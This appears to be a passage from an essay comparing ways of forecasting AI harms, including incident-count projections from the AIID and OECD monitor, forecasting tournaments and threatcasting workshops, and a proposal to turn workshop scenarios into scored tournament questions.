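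Such batches also violate Poisson regression's assumption that events occur independently. If the expected total were exactly 438 and incidents were independent, the actual total would fall within about 40 of it in 19 years out of 20. One editor's research project could add enough incidents to fill much of that margin. The team allowed for extra variation in its simulations, but a statistical model can't predict which country an editor will research next.

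AI companies hold far larger records. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that they had logged tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents. Most were not known to have caused harm, so not all would belong in the AIID. But if companies published even a small share, the yearly total could exceed every projection without any change in how AI agents behave.

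*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes correcting incident counts with methods from disease tracking. One method adjusts for the delay before incidents are found. As a hypothetical example, if editors have usually found 60% of a year's incidents by the following January, a January count of 300 would suggest an eventual total of 500. Another method divides incidents by how much people use the technology. If chatbot incidents double while chatbot use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. The researchers also use Google search trends to separate a real increase in incidents from a burst of public attention.

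*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects monthly AI incidents and hazards using OECD monitor data from January 2018 to October 2024. It uses exponential smoothing, which extends a series while giving recent months more weight than older ones. The middle scenario reaches about 1,000 events a month by 2030, and the worst case exceeds 2,500. In the best case, strong regulation brings the number below its 2024 level.

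In their data, the OECD monitor peaked at 844 events a month in early 2024. Yet Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 435 for the start of 2026 and describes the count as still growing. Part of the gap may come from counting hazards as well as incidents, and the OECD may also have changed how its software sorts the news. Counting both kinds of event, the monitor held about 19,565 in early December 2026, up from about 17,000 in mid-September. That is roughly 1,000 a month, the level the middle scenario projected for 2030, although some of the additions may concern older events. The scenarios range from a decline to a steep rise, so almost any result will fit one of them. The smoothing method uses only past counts, so the claim that regulation would cause the decline is an assumption.

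Totals can also hide a change in the kind of harm. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported cyberattacks that used AI, includes 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks in which AI reportedly did part of the work itself rose much faster, from 13 to 79. Even allowing for reporting bias, a defender would learn more from that change than from a projected total for all malicious use.

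### Four methods on the same tests

| Method | Range of threats | Precision | Accountability | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | Wide, within the organisers' brief | Detailed stories, rarely with probabilities | Weak, because scorers must judge each match | 5 to 15 years for most |
| Expert surveys | Whatever is on the questionnaire | Ratings or probabilities for broad risks | Weak unless the outcome has a clear test | 5 to 100 years |
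| Tournaments | Only the questions asked | A probability, a date and a source | Strong once the answers arrive | Mostly under three years for resolved AI questions |
| Projections | Kinds of harm already recorded | Yearly numbers with ranges | Strong on paper, but reporting changes the count | 5 years, so far tested on one |

Tournaments are clearly the best of these methods for finding out who was right, but they can identify a new danger only if the question writers think to ask about it. For example, nobody seems to have asked forecasters before 2023 whether courts would punish lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented, though the question would have been very easy to settle.

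Question writers also have a reason to avoid important subjects. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions have to be narrow and clear-cut, which real decisions seldom are. Whether chatbots are making lonely people lonelier is harder to turn into a question than the number of fraud complaints, so a police force or health service that relied on tournaments alone might neglect it.

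A narrowly worded forecasting question can also exclude the event that people cared about. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

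### Turning scenarios into questions

Workshops don't score the ideas they produce, and tournaments depend on others to supply ideas, so several researchers have proposed combining the two. In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who co-founded the project that first identified superforecasters, suggested drawing sets of forecasting questions from imagined futures. Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining forecasts with scenario planning. They think officials make little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a decision would change it. They propose conditional questions, such as how likely an outcome is with and without a particular policy.

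Threatcasting flags describe observable events, so they need only a deadline and a source to become tournament questions. One flag from 2016 was that a hacked automated vehicle would cause a death or large compensation. As a tournament question, it could read: "By 31 December 2026, will a court, police force or safety regulator find that someone caused a death by hacking a vehicle's automated driving system?" A participant who answered 30% would score 0.09 if the year ended without such a case.

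Probabilities would also show how much a flag matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants give a threatening future a 10% chance. They expect to see a certain flag by 2028 with 60% probability if that future is on its way, and 20% if it is not. When the flag appears, the chance of the threatening future rises to:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

Seeing a flag might justify more preparation, but the future it points to is still unlikely. If participants thought the flag was equally probable whether or not that future was coming, seeing it would not change their forecast, and the organisers could drop it from the list. Several of the 2016 flags, such as a global recession, would probably have failed this test as signs of an AI threat.

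The combination has drawbacks. Good questions take time to write, and a workshop with 20 scenarios might need a hundred of them. Forecasting programs built on language models could reduce the work. In live comparisons up to May 2026, they did better than the general public but worse than the best human forecasters. A more serious risk is that participants would start to choose scenarios because they are easy to score. Organisers could avoid this by collecting the scenarios before other people write the questions.

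A tournament could measure the gaps in a workshop's list, though neither step would fill them. Participants could forecast what share of the incidents added to the AIID in 2028 will match none of their scenarios. A group that forecast 10% and turned out to have missed half would learn that it had underestimated how much its list left out, which a hit rate would not show.

Researchers have done little to test any of this. In 2020 CSET, the Georgetown centre that later co-organised the propaganda workshop, started a pilot called Foretell. It broke broad scenarios about technology and security into measurable trends and asked volunteers to forecast them. The pilot showed the method was practical, but there appears to be no published trial of whether it leads to better warnings about AI harm. A fair trial would give two similar groups the same briefings and have only one turn its scenarios into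 scored questions. Researchers would then compare both groups' warnings with the incidents of the next few years.
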